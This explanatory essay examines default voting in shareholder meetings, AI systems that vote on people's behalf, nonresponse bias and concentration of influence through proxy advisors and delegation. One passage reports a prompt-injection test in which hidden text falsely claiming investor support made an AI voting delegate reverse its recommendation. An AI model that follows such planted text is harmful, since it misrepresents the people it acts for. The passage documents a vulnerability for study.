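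The law firm Davis Polk, which helped to design Exxon's programme, presents it as one more choice alongside pass-through voting. That is fair for the market as a whole, but somebody who owns Exxon shares directly can't use Vanguard's menu to vote them. As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, is trying to widen the choice through brokers instead. In November 2026 it pressed Robinhood to offer more voting choices, according to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026).

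Vanguard's programme gives some idea of what investors choose when offered several options. In 2026, most of the participating assets went to options other than following company boards, but much of that went to Vanguard's own policy, which nearly always agrees with the boards. There is demand for a different standing instruction, but less than the objections to Exxon's programme might suggest.

Within weeks of the Exxon letter, As You Sow and a coalition of religious investors had asked the SEC to rescind it (ICCR, *Request for Reconsideration and Rescission of No-Action Letter*, 2025). They argued that the programme breaks the rule against proxies for more than one meeting. In October 2025 a Florida police pension fund brought a class action against Exxon and its directors, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

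New York City's comptroller instead submitted a shareholder proposal asking Exxon to offer several independent voting options. In the proposal's text, which appears in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*, the comptroller supports the goal of higher turnout but accuses Exxon of inconsistency. In 2019 the company had wanted regulators to ban institutions from automatically voting by preset policies as soon as a proxy advisor issued its recommendations. The comptroller argued that those policies were at least the investors' own, whereas Exxon's programme offers only a policy written by the board.

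The proposal failed in May 2026 with 23.5% in favour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). Enrolled shares would have followed the board's recommendation on this proposal too. If the board opposed it, as boards usually do with such proposals, the enrolled shares were voted to preserve the programme, but there were too few to change the result. Without them, support would have been only about one percentage point higher.

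### Early enrolment

Hunter says these programmes were little used in the 2026 season. Few companies had one, but more than 100,000 shareholders with over 3% of Exxon's shares had enrolled in Exxon's by 1 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). That is about 8% of Exxon's retail-held shares in under six months, twice the participation rate, measured by assets, that Vanguard reached after more than three years.

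The people who enrolled don't seem to be typical small shareholders. ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026) reports that just over 3.6 billion shares, or 87.8% of the total, were represented at the meeting. This implies that 3% of the company is about 120 million shares, or an average of roughly a thousand for each person enrolled. A holding that size is worth many times what the median retail account held across all its companies. A few very large holders may have pulled up the average, but the programme appears to have appealed most to people with a lot of Exxon stock.

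Such people were also more likely to have been voting already. If they would have voted with the board anyway, enrolling them saved them some trouble but did not raise turnout. Exxon could settle this by publishing how many of the enrolled shares had been voted the year before.

Enrolling every silent shareholder in a standing instruction to vote with the board could make a protest look smaller, as Goldman's 2025 ballot on executive pay shows. About a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for two executives. Out of every 100 shares, about 50 were voted in favour, 25 against and 25 not at all. If the unvoted shares had all been voted with the board, opposition would have fallen from a third of the votes to a quarter, even though no shareholder had changed her mind. When a vote on pay is advisory, the board learns mainly from the size of the opposition.

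### Items missing from the ballot

A shareholder who returns her proxy form may still have given no instruction on some proposals, because the form has no box for those that another shareholder presents at the meeting and the company did not include in its materials. In some circumstances, the company can already vote her shares on such proposals at its own discretion. In September 2026 the SEC proposed amending Rule 14a-4 to allow this in more circumstances. Under the amendment, shareholders could tick a box to prevent this for their own shares.

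The change matters more because the SEC proposed scrapping the federal rule on shareholder proposals at the same time. If companies then left more proposals out of their materials, shareholders would raise more of them this way. Suppose holders of 30 shares return their forms, and a shareholder then raises a proposal the company opposes. If holders of six of those shares have ticked the box, the company can vote the other 24 against the proposal, even if some of their holders would have supported it.

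The alternatives the SEC considered included reversing the default of the check box and requiring a separate box for each proposal. With the default reversed, a company could vote a person's shares only if she had said it could. She would have the same options under either default, but the evidence on defaults suggests that the company would get far fewer votes.

### What silence means in an AI system

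The organisation that runs an AI system usually decides how to treat a user's silence. A chatbot's developer, for example, can train on a user's conversations unless she objects, or only if she agrees. The user has a choice under both defaults, but a developer that wants more data has an obvious reason to prefer the first. She may also take the default as advice about what is safe or normal.

Several ways of handling silent shares have close counterparts in AI. Developers can leave unrated answers out of the training data, which is like not counting a vote. An employer that picks the settings for all its staff acts as the intermediary. An agent that carries on when nobody answers its prompt treats silence as approval, while one that waits treats it as refusal. Approving a whole class of actions in advance, as some coding tools allow, is a standing instruction. Less obviously, a developer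 does something like mirror voting when it trains a model on the ratings of people who responded and then gives the result to everyone, because it assumes the silent users would have rated answers the same way.

An enrolled Exxon shareholder's votes have no effect until the meeting, so she can still read the proxy statement and change them. A user who gives an agent automatic approval to delete files lacks this protection, because the agent can act at once and the user may learn of a mistake only after the files are gone.

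## AI systems that answer in a person's place

Exxon's standing instruction casts the same votes for everyone who signs it. An AI representative would predict what each person thinks and vote accordingly, so each shareholder who doesn't vote could have their own default. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for people who own shares through funds, partly because so few of them had picked a policy in Vanguard's programme. The paper describes a design but reports no trial, so evidence on whether it would work has to come from other research.

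### From answers to a vote

A representative needs some record of what the person thinks. Fulay and colleagues would ask investors about their background and their views on particular policies, when they join and periodically afterwards. Some questions would be open-ended so that investors could explain their reasons. A fund that expected many climate proposals would ask about climate in advance. Other systems learn from a long interview or from a person's past choices.

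A language model then predicts how she would vote on a new proposal. In the simpler method, the software uses one model for all investors. It gives the model an investor's answers and the text of the proposal, and has it estimate how likely she is to support the proposal. Developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on records of people's preferences. This can make predictions more accurate, but a model fine-tuned only on environmental votes may be poor at predicting votes on executive pay.

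Giving a model more information about a person does not always improve its predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used a survey in which over 2,000 people answered 500 questions, and tested how well models could predict their answers to 88 others. A small model, gpt-5.4-nano, predicted 56% to 57% of the answers exactly when given the whole transcript, and 62% to 63% when given a condensed version with the answers relevant to each task.

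Under Fulay and colleagues' proposal, the fund adds up the predictions, weighting each by the investor's money:

support = *v*₁*q*₁ + *v*₂*q*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*q*ₙ

Here *v* is an investor's share of the fund and *q* is the predicted probability that she supports the proposal. The fund can split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. It can also round each *q* to a yes or no before adding them up.

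Rounding each investor's predicted support to a yes or no can change how a fund votes. Suppose three investors own 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of supporting a proposal at 40%, 90% and 80%. The weighted sum is 60.5%, so a fund that goes with the majority votes in favour. If the fund rounds first, the largest investor counts as a no, support falls to 45%, and the fund votes against. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round, and few investors would know which method their fund had used.

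Without rounding, investors also have a reason to exaggerate. An investor who mildly favours climate proposals could describe herself as passionate about them, raising her *q* from 80% to nearly 100%. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to analyse this problem, treating what people tell their AI proxies as a strategic choice.

After a vote, the investor would get a notice of the decision and the reasons for it. She could then correct a misreading or add context, but this would mostly improve later votes. Another option is to send difficult questions back to the person. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tried this with paid survey workers. The model's answer was used when its stated confidence was above 75%, which happened for 51% of questions, and the worker answered the rest. That would halve a conscientious person's workload,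 but a shareholder who ignores ballots would probably also ignore the returned questions.

Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. These predictions might produce better votes, but they would be much harder to check. A fund can compare an ordinary prediction with the vote an investor casts, but it can't observe the vote she would have cast after a month of study. If the model's prediction differs from her stated view, she therefore has no easy way to tell whether it is wiser or wrong.

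### How well models predict individuals

The best-known results come from a study led by Joon Sung Park, in which models answered survey questions on behalf of about 1,000 people. People often change their answers when asked again, so the researchers divided the models' accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the model predicted a person's answers as well as her own earlier answers did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that models given an interview with the person scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Models given only demographics, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so the interview added 0.09. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66.

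*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that personal detail barely improved models' accuracy. Models given rich data about each person had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. Random answers score this high because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The rich data made the models somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others, but the models' answers still varied less than people's.

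A model can keep its average error low by predicting something close to the typical answer for everyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this in many of its tests on personality questionnaires. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but even its improvement was limited. A model like this would represent people with ordinary views well, but it would in effect cast the average person's vote for people with unusual views, who have the most to gain from a personalized default.

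The results are better for political choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) asked people in Brazil to choose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of two presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. It compared the predictions of six models with a rule that assumes people prefer whatever the candidate on their own side proposes. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, against 71% for the rule. The rule did better in the other three comparisons, all of which involved liberals choosing one of Bolsonaro's proposals. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do. The six models included LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, so current models may well do better.

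Accuracy also differed between political groups in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), where the models predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive members best and those of groups at the political extremes worst. They had trouble predicting when centrist members would vote against their own group, which can't be predicted from group membership alone.

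A shareholder's AI representative would have to outperform some very simple rules. Retail shareholders who vote support management about 85% of the time, so a representative that predicted their votes correctly 85% of the time might be no better than Exxon's instruction to follow the board. Jackson and Zytnick (2025), in *Individual Investor Ideology*, found that a single dimension, roughly how favourably a person views management, explains 56% of the variation in individual investors' votes. One question about trust in management might therefore provide much of the information that a long interview would.

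A model that is accurate about individuals can also get the total wrong. Suppose 52% of a fund's investors support a proposal, all with equal stakes, and the model misreads a fifth of supporters and a fifth of opponents. It is right 80% of the time and predicts 51.2% support, so the proposal still wins. A better model that misreads a fifth of supporters but only a tenth of opponents is right almost 85% of the time, but it predicts 46.4% support, so the fund votes the wrong way. Adding more investors would not help, because the model would still misread supporters more often than opponents.

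### How people feel about being represented

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI representatives on AI policy questions. Each of the 746 US participants tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for her in a discussion among agents. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget alone.

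Participants were most satisfied when they took part themselves, rating direct discussion 7.6 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues say that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, representatives closed just over half of the gap. Participants rated the representative and direct discussion about equally fair, and they generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately.

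These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that someone who ignores an invitation to vote would sit through an interview, because the participants were volunteers from an online research panel who had already agreed to answer questions. When an agent spoke for them, participants revised their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. The difference is small, but it fits the worry that people who delegate a discussion miss a chance to change their minds.

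The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if she had told her agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state her preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. Two people with identical views could therefore have unequal influence because one knew how to instruct her agent. Eighty percent of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

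### AI in company votes

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced outside proxy advisors for US votes with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) relays press reports that the platform will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. Paul Weiss' *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis* goes further and says the firm will use AI tools to "make voting decisions". Paul Weiss puts the firm's assets at about $4 trillion, but *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) puts them at more than $7 trillion. Neither figure measures the value of the shares voted through the platform, because not all of the assets are US shares.

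Proxy IQ takes over the proxy advisor's job but gives investors no more say in how their shares are voted. J.P. Morgan Asset Management votes according to its own view of its clients' interests, and admits in its *Investment Stewardship Report* that "we cannot always reconcile our view with the views of individual clients". Committees of senior staff oversee the voting, and the firm has 31 specialists in voting and engagement worldwide. Each would have about a hundred US meetings to cover, mostly in the same few months, though portfolio managers share the work. If they have no time to question the recommendations, the firm will still be robo-voting, with Proxy IQ in place of the advisor.

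US regulators are interested in the idea. In a January speech, Daly, the SEC's head of investment management, imagined an AI agent that would assess hundreds of proxy statements against a manager's values at almost no cost (*SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He added that people would need to review its output. Making the recommendations cheaper to produce would not reduce the work of reviewing them.

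Some AI advisors can make recommendations without shareholders' opinions. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) trains a model to predict how a company's share price would react to a proposal passing or failing, then recommends whichever result has the better predicted reaction. That might suit an investor who cares only about returns, but it would not represent one who would accept a lower return to reduce pollution.

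In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes testing a personal voting delegate he built. He explained his views on corporate governance to a model and gave it a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI. The model recommended the vote he would have cast. Hall then added a message to the proposal that human readers couldn't see. It falsely claimed that large investors and both main proxy advisors supported the proposal, and the model reversed its recommendation.

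Hall also instructed a model to imitate ISS. It agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 shareholder proposals, but small changes to the wording of his instructions noticeably changed the rate. This was an informal test with older models, and current ones may be harder to manipulate. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt Fulay and colleagues' description of AI representatives as "incorruptible". A company or an activist who writes a proposal can test different wordings on the same models that investors use.

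### AI delegates in token votes

Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already let AI agents vote. A DAO is an online group whose members vote with digital tokens and whose software can carry out the result. Few members bother to vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) argues that AI agents would eliminate low turnout because they can vote at any time according to a member's stated preferences. It also warns that members may trust their agents too much and fail to notice when circumstances change.

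*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents in the UOMI Network vote for token holders according to preset rules. These rules are closer to standing instructions than to predictions of what each member thinks. Other projects are less advanced. *DAO-AI* (2025) mentions proposals for personal voting agents at Arbitrum, another blockchain project. House of Stake, which runs votes for the NEAR blockchain, has explored an assistant that might summarise proposals, join discussions and eventually vote by itself. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that no DAO yet limits the share of votes that AI agents may cast. If every member had an agent that voted, turnout would reach 100% even if no member had read a proposal.

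### Paid workers who use a model

People who do paid work for AI developers and researchers can hand it to a model without telling anyone. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and software that recognises machine-written text to estimate that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

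That estimate is now more than three years old, and it measured writing, not judging. Workers who choose the better of two answers submit only a click, so keystrokes and writing style reveal little about whether they used a model. The rate for such work could be lower, because choosing is quick anyway, or higher, because cheating is harder to detect and today's models are much better and more widely used. Workers paid by the task still earn more per hour if a model does it, just as a fund manager saves money by following an advisor.

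If raters let AI systems answer for them, a developer that buys human ratings to correct its model could be paying for ratings from another model, or even from its own. Any flaw that the rating model cannot detect would pass the check, and the records would still show that a person had approved the answer.

### Whether a representative is better than a default

The case for AI representatives is strongest for people who would otherwise say nothing. A default that always follows the board does little for a small shareholder who cares about pollution, and even a mediocre prediction of her views might bring her vote closer to them. A representative costs little to run and can read every proposal. Fulay and colleagues point out that delegating to AI might increase retail investors' influence, because they have so little now.

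But an AI representative still needs information about a person's views, and the people who most need a representative are the least likely to provide it. Only about one in 40 eligible Vanguard investors has made a single choice from a menu, which takes far less effort than an interview. A fund could instead guess people's views from their age, location and account size. The survey research shows that such guesses can be nearly as accurate as ones that use personal answers, but the fund would then be voting on behalf of people who had never told it their views.

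Fulay and colleagues warn that investors who hand over every decision may become even less engaged and, over time, less able to understand the issues. They also hope that a notice explaining a surprising vote will draw people in. The evidence from shareholder voting supports the warning. Most retail shareholders already ignore the emails and letters that ask for their votes, and a notice about a vote that has already happened gives them even less reason to act. Errors would then go uncorrected except among the few who read the notices.

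A further problem for AI oversight is who supplies the model. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment with human participants, a single Google model interviewed people, spoke for them and drafted the budget for AI safety, and most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. The experiment decided nothing, so this did no harm. But if a developer set its real policies this way, it would learn what users think of its model only through that model. A model that tended to understate one kind of complaint would understate it in the interview, the discussion and the final draft. Using another company's model would help only if it did not share the bias.

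A fund company could test much of this. It could recruit a random sample of investors, paying enough to include people who normally ignore their ballots. It would collect the input that a representative needs, then pay the investors to study real proposals and vote. The company could compare each person's votes with her representative's votes, the board's recommendations, the policy she would have picked from a menu, and a guess based only on demographics. It would need to report contested proposals separately, because almost any method does well on routine ones. It would also need to break down the results by wealth, age and politics, and check whether the errors cancelled out in the total. An AI developer could run the same test with users' considered judgements of its chatbot's answers, using its own model and a competitor's as representatives.

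Measuring disengagement would take several years. The company could offer representatives to a random half of a group of investors and leave the rest with ordinary ballots. It could then track how much each half knew about the votes and how often they stepped in. In a mock ballot, it could also make some representatives vote against their owners' stated views and count how many owners noticed. If hardly any did, the right to override a representative would protect few people.

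## How silence and delegation concentrate influence

When few people respond, the result may not reflect what the whole group wants, because those who answer may want something different from those who stay silent. If another person or firm can cast the silent people's votes, it may end up deciding for everyone. An accurate AI representative for each silent person would avoid both problems, but no fund or developer has shown that it can build one.

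### When those who answer are different

Statisticians call the first problem nonresponse bias. Its size is

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

Here *r* is the response rate, *R* is the average among people who answered, and *N* is the average among those who didn't. The average for the whole group is *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*, and the bias is *R* minus that average.

Suppose a developer asks users whether its chatbot should remember their conversations, and 3% answer. Of those, 60% say yes, but only 40% of the silent users would have. The developer sees 60% support, when support among all users is 40.6%. The bias is 0.97 × 20, or 19.4 percentage points, and it hides the fact that a clear majority of users are against the feature.

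The formula for this bias does not include the number of answers. Thirty answers from 1,000 users and 660,000 from 22 million are both a 3% response rate, so they are equally biased if the gap between responders and non-responders is the same. The larger sample has less random error, which makes its estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Raising the response rate reduces the bias only slowly. With the same 20-point gap, a 30% response rate still leaves a bias of 14 points, and reducing it to five points would require a 75% response rate. A campaign for more responses can increase the bias if it mainly attracts people with strong views. If the rate rises from 3% to 10% but the gap widens from 20 points to 25, the bias grows to 22.5 points.

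Without a gap there is no bias, however few people answer. But the organiser knows *r* and *R*, not *N*. Differences between large and small shareholders, and between regular and occasional voters, suggest that the gap is real in shareholder votes on environmental questions, but they don't show how people who never vote would answer.

A simulation based on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau shows how silence can change a decision. Residents each distributed a fixed number of points among local projects competing for money. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) used survey data from 222 of the voters to simulate the result if the less expert half had stayed silent. A free clothes exchange and a boule project would have lost their funding. These two had received 64% of their points from the silent half, compared with 26% for the two projects that replaced them. The researchers chose who would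 be silent, so the simulation does not measure how often real abstention changes a result.

### When unused votes end up in one hand

The second problem needs a different measure. One option is the effective number of deciders. To find it, take each decider's share of the votes, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. If 1,000 people each cast one vote, each share is 0.001, the squares add up to 0.001, and the effective number is 1,000.

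Now suppose that only 30 of them vote independently, and the other 970 votes go to a single default, such as a fund manager. The squares add up to 0.97² + 30 × 0.001², or 0.94093, and the effective number is about 1.06. The 30 have still voted, but the manager decides almost as if they weren't there. Other ways of treating the 970 votes give very different numbers:

| What happens to the 970 silent votes | Effective number of deciders |
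|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 30 |
| Mirrored, in proportion to the 30 | 30 |
| Split equally among ten delegates | 10.6 |
| Given to one default | 1.06 |

A higher number does not mean a more representative result. The number is 30 whether the silent votes are left out or mirrored, and neither method changes the nonresponse bias. A manager who knew what all 970 silent voters wanted, and split their votes accordingly, would remove the bias but still control 97% of the votes.

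The measure is also only a rough guide to who can change the outcome. Two people with 51% and 49% of the votes have an effective number of almost 2, but the person with 51% always wins. A block far short of a majority can also decide an evenly balanced vote. Suppose one person controls 50 of 1,000 votes, and the other 950 voters each vote by tossing a fair coin. Their votes will nearly cancel out, and the block will decide the result almost nine times in ten.

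Real votes are rarely that even, but close ones are common enough to matter. Lux, Choe and Terry (2026), in *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors*, cite BlackRock data from 2019 in which nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals passed or failed by a margin of 10% or less.

### Silence when votes are unequal

If some people have more votes than others, silence concentrates influence even when nobody else can cast the unused votes. In DAOs, for example, members normally have votes in proportion to the tokens they own. Suppose one member holds 30% of the tokens and 700 others hold 0.1% each. If everyone votes, the effective number of deciders is 11. If only 35 of the small holders vote, the large holder casts 90% of the votes, and the effective number falls to 1.25. The large holder has an outright majority whenever fewer than 300 of the small holders vote.

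Many DAOs also let members delegate their votes, which in this case could spread power more evenly. If 300 of the silent members gave their votes to one delegate, the delegate and the large holder would each have 47% of the votes cast. The effective number would rise to 2.2, and if those two disagreed, the 35 small holders who voted could decide the result by voting together. If the 300 delegated to the large holder instead, they would only enlarge that holder's existing majority.

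Several DAOs control billions of dollars and use delegated voting to run their operations, according to *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), which draws on Hall and Miyazaki's 2024 study of 18 DAOs.

### How far proxy advisors move votes

Shareholder votes provide the best measurements of how much influence one adviser to many voters can have. Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* reports that in 2021 ISS had 48% of the market for voting advice and Glass Lewis had 42%, measured by their clients' assets. Many studies put their combined share at 97%, but ISS has said it cannot confirm that. By Shu's figures, the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.4 advisers of equal size.

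An advisor does not control all of its clients' votes, however, because many clients have it apply their own voting policies. ISS alone applied about 480 such policies in 2025, as Lux and colleagues note. An advisor's influence depends on how many votes change when its recommendation does. That is hard to measure because shareholders who vote with the advisor against a bad pay plan might have opposed it without any advice.

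Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen avoided this problem by using a rule that ISS followed in 2010 and 2011. ISS compared each company's shareholder return (share-price gains plus dividends) over one year and over three years with the median for its industry. If both returns were below the median, ISS examined the company's pay plan in depth and was more likely to oppose it. For companies near the median, small movements in share prices determined which side they fell on. Companies just above and just below it should therefore have had equally good pay plans on average, but those just below were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Comparing cases on either side of such a threshold is called a regression discontinuity design.

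ISS opposed about 10% of pay plans just above the threshold and 25% just below it. Malenko and Shen (2018) estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. Since only an extra 15% of companies just below the threshold received one, this implies that average support was just under four points lower there (0.15 × 25).

The researchers checked whether something other than ISS's advice could explain the drop. The drop did not appear in 2012, after ISS had stopped using the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied. Companies on either side of the threshold were similar in other respects, and the researchers found no sign that any had manipulated their returns to get over it.

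The estimate covers only pay votes in those two years at companies near the threshold. But ordinary regressions, which don't rely on the threshold, gave an effect of 23 to 25 points across different groups of companies in 2010 and 2011, and 25 to 29 points over a longer period. Malenko and Shen take this to suggest that the estimate may hold more widely, if the regressions are as reliable in other years as they seem to be in 2010 and 2011.

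Shu instead compared an advisor's clients with other investors who voted on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely to vote against that director than investors who did not use ISS. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. Some of these differences may arise because investors hire the advisor whose views they already share.

The software seems to matter as well as the advice. Among investors who bought recommendations from both firms, those who voted through ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those who used Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. They may have chosen the platform of the advisor they preferred, but the result is also consistent with a tendency to leave filled-in votes unchanged.

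Proxy advisors occasionally reverse a recommendation before the vote. *Firm Responses to Proxy Advisor Recommendations* (Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek, 2025) examined 3,575 cases from 2011 to 2022 in which ISS or Glass Lewis had opposed a US company's pay plan. The company published a rebuttal in about 11% of them. In 32 cases an advisor then changed its recommendation, and shareholder support was about 25% higher on average. Companies whose rebuttals didn't change the advisor's recommendation got no more support than companies that didn't publish one.

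Shareholders may have listened to the company as well as to the advisor. The advisor probably switched where the company's rebuttal was strongest, and a strong rebuttal might have persuaded some shareholders directly. Others may have voted before the rebuttal came out. Ertimur and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which companies said that up to 40% of their shares were voted in line with ISS within 48 hours of its recommendation. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, helped to run the survey, so the figure may be too high.

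Some estimates are lower. In *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance*, Gosling (2020) reviewed the research and put the effect of a negative ISS recommendation at 10 to 25 points, around half the opposition such proposals typically face. One of the lower estimates, 10 to 15 points, comes from a study of British pay votes that Gosling worked on at the accounting firm PwC. The study compared how the same institutions voted when they were among a company's ten largest shareholders and when they weren't.

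Proxy advisors do not seem to have lost influence since JPMorgan and Wells Fargo replaced them with AI tools. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock et al., 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, pay proposals that ISS opposed at S&P 500 companies received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed. The gap was 26 points a year earlier. For directors, it narrowed slightly, from 13.3 points to 12.6. These raw gaps include any opposition that would have arisen without ISS's advice.

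Even a block as large as a quarter of the votes is usually not enough to defeat a pay plan. At widely held companies in 2026, plans that ISS opposed received 56.9% support on average, according to *2026 Say-on-Pay Results*. A plan normally fails only if other shareholders, including some large ones that do their own research, also oppose it.

The votes that change with ISS's recommendations also come mainly from investors with little reason to study the question. Gosling reports that in Iliev and Lowry's study, funds with the least to gain from doing their own research followed ISS's negative recommendations 73% of the time, compared with 22% for funds with the most to gain.

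### Delegates in the German Pirate Party

In liquid democracy, a person can vote on every question herself or give her vote to someone she trusts, and she can take it back at any time. The delegate can pass the vote on to a third person, so a popular delegate may accumulate hundreds of votes.

The German Pirate Party, which campaigned for looser copyright laws, ran the largest such system. Members used software called LiquidFeedback to vote on policy proposals, and could delegate their votes on a single issue, a subject area or everything. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the system's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations. Most voters held no delegations, while 38 held more than 100 at some point. Delegations became more unequally distributed over time.

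These "super-voters" changed fewer results than their critics feared. When Kling and colleagues removed all the delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Delegates who had enough votes to reverse a result did so only about a third of the time, and the most powerful delegates used this power relatively less often than ordinary delegates did. Kling and colleagues suggest that members chose their delegates carefully, and that delegates held back because their votes were public and members could withdraw their support immediately. If so, we should expect less restraint from someone whose votes are secret or whose power is hard to revoke.

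But removing the delegated votes treats everyone who delegated as silent. It doesn't show what would have happened if they had voted for themselves, and they might well have voted differently from their delegates. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegates on only 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two members picked at random.

Delegates also made proposals more likely to pass. As members gained experience, the share of their own votes in favour fell from about 80% to below 50%. Including the votes that delegates cast for them, the share settled at about 70%, just above the two-thirds that a proposal typically needed. Kling and colleagues regard this as a stabilising influence that saved the party from deadlock. A more critical reading is that delegates helped to pass proposals that experienced members were inclined to reject.

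The super-voters' restraint also didn't satisfy the party's members. Many users stopped taking part after a dispute about whether super-voters made the system undemocratic. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) reasonably argues that a more even distribution of power can be desirable even if the powerful have behaved well so far. Power may become more concentrated if people prefer delegates who are already popular, but *Resilient Liquid Democracy* notes that nobody has measured how strong that preference is.

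### When delegating to experts helps

A group can make worse decisions when its members give their votes to someone who knows more. As with the nine funds that all switched to one advisor, the group can lose more from having fewer independent judgements than it gains from having better ones.

Mooers and colleagues proved that a little delegation can always help under certain conditions. In their model, everyone wants the group to choose the right one of two answers, and everyone knows who the experts are. The other voters range from as well informed as the experts to barely better than a coin toss. In any group with at least two non-experts, some pattern of delegation makes the majority right more often than if everyone votes, but only people with the weakest information should delegate.

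The researchers then tested whether people delegate sparingly enough. In the first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, had to work out which of two boxes contained a prize. Each got a hint and knew how reliable it was: 70% for experts, and somewhere between 50% and 70% for the rest. In groups of five with one expert, the theory gives these chances of a correct decision:

| How the group of five decides | Chance of being right |
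|---|---|
| All non-experts delegate to the expert | 70.0% |
| Everyone votes | 71.7% |
| Non-experts delegate about a fifth of the time | 73.1% |

Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have. In three of the four versions of the experiment, their groups did slightly worse than they would have if everyone had voted. The differences were not statistically significant, partly because delegation and having everyone vote usually gave the same answer. So the researchers used the participants' choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and looked only at the decisions on which the two methods disagreed. In about 70% of the simulations for groups of five, and 67% for groups of 15, having everyone vote was right more often than delegation.

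People may have delegated so much because someone whose hint is 55% reliable compares it with the expert's 70% and forgets that others are delegating too. To test whether showing exact percentages had caused this, the researchers ran a second experiment without them. They recruited 550 people online, who watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and then judged whether some of the dots were drifting left or right. Half of the participants could delegate to people who had recently scored in the top fifth, but nobody knew exactly their own accuracy or the experts'. Delegation was again common, and having everyone vote beat it in 87% to 97% of the simulations, depending on group size.

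The other half could abstain but not delegate, an option the first experiment also tested. People abstained much less often than they delegated, and groups that could abstain did about as well as if everyone had voted. Abstaining leaves the decision to everyone who still votes, while delegating gives one expert more weight. This is some reason to leave out the votes of people who stay silent rather than give them to one person, at least when the remaining voters are reasonably well informed and want the same thing as those who don't vote.

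Delegation helps more when experts know much more than everyone else. If a group has one expert who is right 90% of the time and four people who are right between 50% and 70% of the time, the best pattern of delegation would make a correct decision 14% more likely than having everyone vote. Abstention would achieve almost exactly the same improvement, because the expert gains influence when the least informed people don't vote.

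Limiting how many votes one delegate can hold also reduces the danger. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) describes theoretical work by Kahng and colleagues, who found that delegation cannot guarantee more accurate decisions than direct voting when people choose delegates without central coordination. However, a central system that caps each delegate's votes can be at least as accurate as direct voting.

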